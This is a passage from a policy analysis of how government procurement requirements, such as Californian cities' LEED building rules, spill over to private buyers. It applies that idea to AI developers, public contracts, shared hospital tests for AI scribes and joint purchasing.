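The most careful measurement is in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), which uses data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of these cities required their new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a rating scheme that awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land. These rules applied only to the cities' own buildings, so any increase they caused in private LEED buildings was a side effect.

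Cities that set green standards for their own buildings tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, and might have had more green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had no such rule but had a similar size and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars. Each year under the rule was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED green-building certification, about 30% of the average total of 7.4 for the whole period. City governments registered only about 0.56 more buildings a year, or one extra public building for nearly every four extra private ones.

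Private registrations were also higher in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. These cities had 0.15 more a year than similar cities elsewhere, or 12% of their average total. The adopting cities may also have given green projects faster building permits, but that would not explain the difference, because they do not issue permits for their neighbours. A comparison of the same cities before and after the rule gave a weaker result. The estimate for the neighbours was statistically significant, but the estimate for the adopting cities, though still positive, was not. The evidence for a spillover is therefore good but not conclusive.

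The effect seems to have come through architects and contractors. Developers hesitated to plan green buildings because few architects and contractors knew how to make them, and architects hesitated to learn because few developers asked for them. The city's rule guaranteed some work for those who did learn. Adopting cities gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than the similar cities they were matched with, and an architect who had passed the exam, which cost about $350, could offer the same skill to any private client. Simcoe and Toffel found less support for two other explanations. They did not find a larger effect in greener cities, as they would expect if the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED. Nor did they find a larger effect in small markets with little competition, as they would expect if existing suppliers had mainly cut their prices.

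A public requirement can also create a service that other customers then use. The simple model leaves this out because it covers only one supplier at a time. This could happen with AI testing. If thirty hospitals demanded a test like Lyon's, some firm would probably hire clinicians who know how to score notes, and a private clinic that could never have organised such a test could order one from that firm.

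Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result to markets where the government buys little. Government accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair. Owners also had a financial reason to certify, since certified buildings rent for 3 to 5% more. And LEED was just becoming the leading standard when the cities chose it. The study shows that LEED registrations spread, but it did not measure energy savings, so it only suggests that those spread too.

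### How much do AI developers earn from public buyers?

Public buyers are a small part of the market for the most capable language models. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The Department of Defense's agreement with Anthropic allowed up to $200 million in spending, which would have been about 1.2% of that revenue even if the department had spent it all in one quarter. That may be one reason Anthropic was able to refuse the department's terms.

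State contracts are smaller still. The median one is worth about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or about $143,000 a year if it runs for the average seven years. Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a minute. The median is based on contracts from 2023 or earlier for all sorts of software, much of it from small specialist firms, and a few very large contracts could raise the total well above what the median suggests. But a single state agency has little revenue to offer a leading developer.

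Sometimes government sales bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their chat products for $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. Anthropic's 40% discount of October 2026 is much smaller. Taken literally, the model implies that a developer would refuse any costly requirement attached to a $1 sale. Developers still accepted many federal terms, presumably for much the same reasons as the carmakers. The sales expose federal employees to the product, and they may want it when the agency has to pay full price.

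A developer's hope of later sales gives an agency some bargaining power, but a cheap deal weakens the agency's remedies, because withholding part of a $1 fee would put little pressure on the developer. If the agency's staff come to depend on the product during the cheap year, the developer will be in the stronger position when the price goes up.

Public buyers can matter more to a firm that builds a product on someone else's model. Public hospitals are most of the British market for AI scribes, so a supplier such as Tandem would find it hard to ignore a requirement that many of them shared. Public buyers may also matter more to smaller model developers than to the largest ones. A European developer that earned a fifth of its revenue from governments might accept a demand that OpenAI would refuse. Its private customers would then benefit too, but most people use the models of its larger rivals.

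### Which AI requirements would reach other customers?

Developers already keep separate government versions of their products. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own part of Microsoft's cloud. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it says refuse less often when working with classified material. Once a developer has such a version, it has already paid much of S, so adding another government requirement costs little more than the requirement itself.

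Requirements that a supplier can meet by changing settings are the least likely to affect other customers. A government can ask for a filter on certain answers, a shorter period for keeping data, or logs that export to its own servers. The supplier can switch these on for that government without changing the product for anyone else. The GSA clause's limits on the use of government data probably work this way. They protect the agency, but a private clinic gets the same protection only if it asks and the supplier agrees. The Commission hopes that private firms will adopt its cloud assurance levels, but a provider can also meet those with a separate European service.

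Documentation spreads to other customers more easily. Most large developers publish the model card and acceptable use policy that OMB asks for, so private customers can read them too. But having to publish a document leads a developer to change its product only if the truth would be embarrassing. Having to report a high error rate can have that effect, especially if competitors have to report theirs.

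Changes to the underlying model are the most likely to reach every customer, if the developer makes them. The expensive early stage of training usually serves all of a developer's customers, and repeating it for one government would cost far more than most governments spend on AI, so a developer that changes this stage will normally give the result to everybody. But developers also have the most reason to refuse these changes, because they are costly and may make the model worse for other customers. For example, if a government wanted detailed material on dangerous viruses left out of the training data, a drug company might find the model less useful and move to a competitor. The developer would have to count that loss as part of R.

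A requirement to resist hidden instructions is different, because almost every customer wants models that do this. A bank that lets a model read its letters has the same problem as Lyon. The developer could earn back some of the cost from private customers, or at least keep them. For the same reason, it would probably have worked on the problem even if no government had asked. A public requirement can still make the developer act sooner, or set a figure where it had only promised to improve. As with the 1967 cars, it will be hard to tell afterwards how much of the improvement was due to public buyers.

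Timing also affects the cost. Developers train new models regularly, and changing the plan for the next model is much cheaper than retraining a finished one. Congress gave the carmakers fifteen months between GSA's standards and the first cars that had to meet them. A public buyer that wants a change to the underlying model could likewise set a stricter limit for the second year of the contract, provided it includes that limit in the tender.

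### Buying together, or asking for the same thing

Public buyers can raise the profit at stake by purchasing together. In the invented example, it takes eighteen hospitals to get the approval screen for everyone, and seventeen would not get it even for themselves. When the supplier is a product firm, a regional purchasing group could bring together that many buyers.

Towns' contracts are not large enough to change what a leading developer sells to everyone else. At the third quarter's rate, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would be about $6.8 billion a year, equal to 6,800 contracts with Anthropic worth $1 million a year each, all with the same requirement. A central government could come closer to that share than any group of towns, especially the US federal government, which already uses one clause for many of its agencies. Even so, its bargaining power would come partly from things other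 than money, such as its goodwill and its ability to regulate.

Buying together also makes a bad choice more expensive. Europe and the United States both chose OSI, and if agencies had followed the requirement more closely, they would have bought a great deal of equipment that could not communicate with most other networks without additional hardware or software. A joint AI requirement should therefore allow exceptions, as Decision 87/95 did, and be reviewed as soon as there are results.

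The Californian cities achieved their effect without a joint contract. Each wrote its own rule, but nine in ten of the purchasing rules in Simcoe and Toffel's study named LEED, so an architect could learn one standard and use it across cities. Hospitals could similarly share a test. If Lyon, Marseille and Lille all used the same method for counting invented facts, a supplier would need to prepare for only one test, even if each hospital set its own limit. Sharing a test would also carry less legal risk under the AI Act than a national order to every hospital.

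Publishing the results would help private customers directly, much as the Safety Board's proposed grades might have helped car buyers. If a clinic reads that one scribe invents facts in 3 notes per 1,000 and another in 9 per 1,000, it has a reason to pay more for the first. The hospitals would have to say in the tender that they will publish the scores, because bidders could otherwise claim that they are confidential.

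Simcoe and Toffel warn that government purchasing can lock a market into the standard the government picks, which is worse if firms designed that standard to head off stricter rules. A fixed limit can also discourage the best suppliers from improving. If every hospital accepts 10 faulty notes in 1,000 and rewards nothing better, a firm that could get down to 3 may not bother. Scoring bids higher for results clearly below the limit would give the firm a reason to try.
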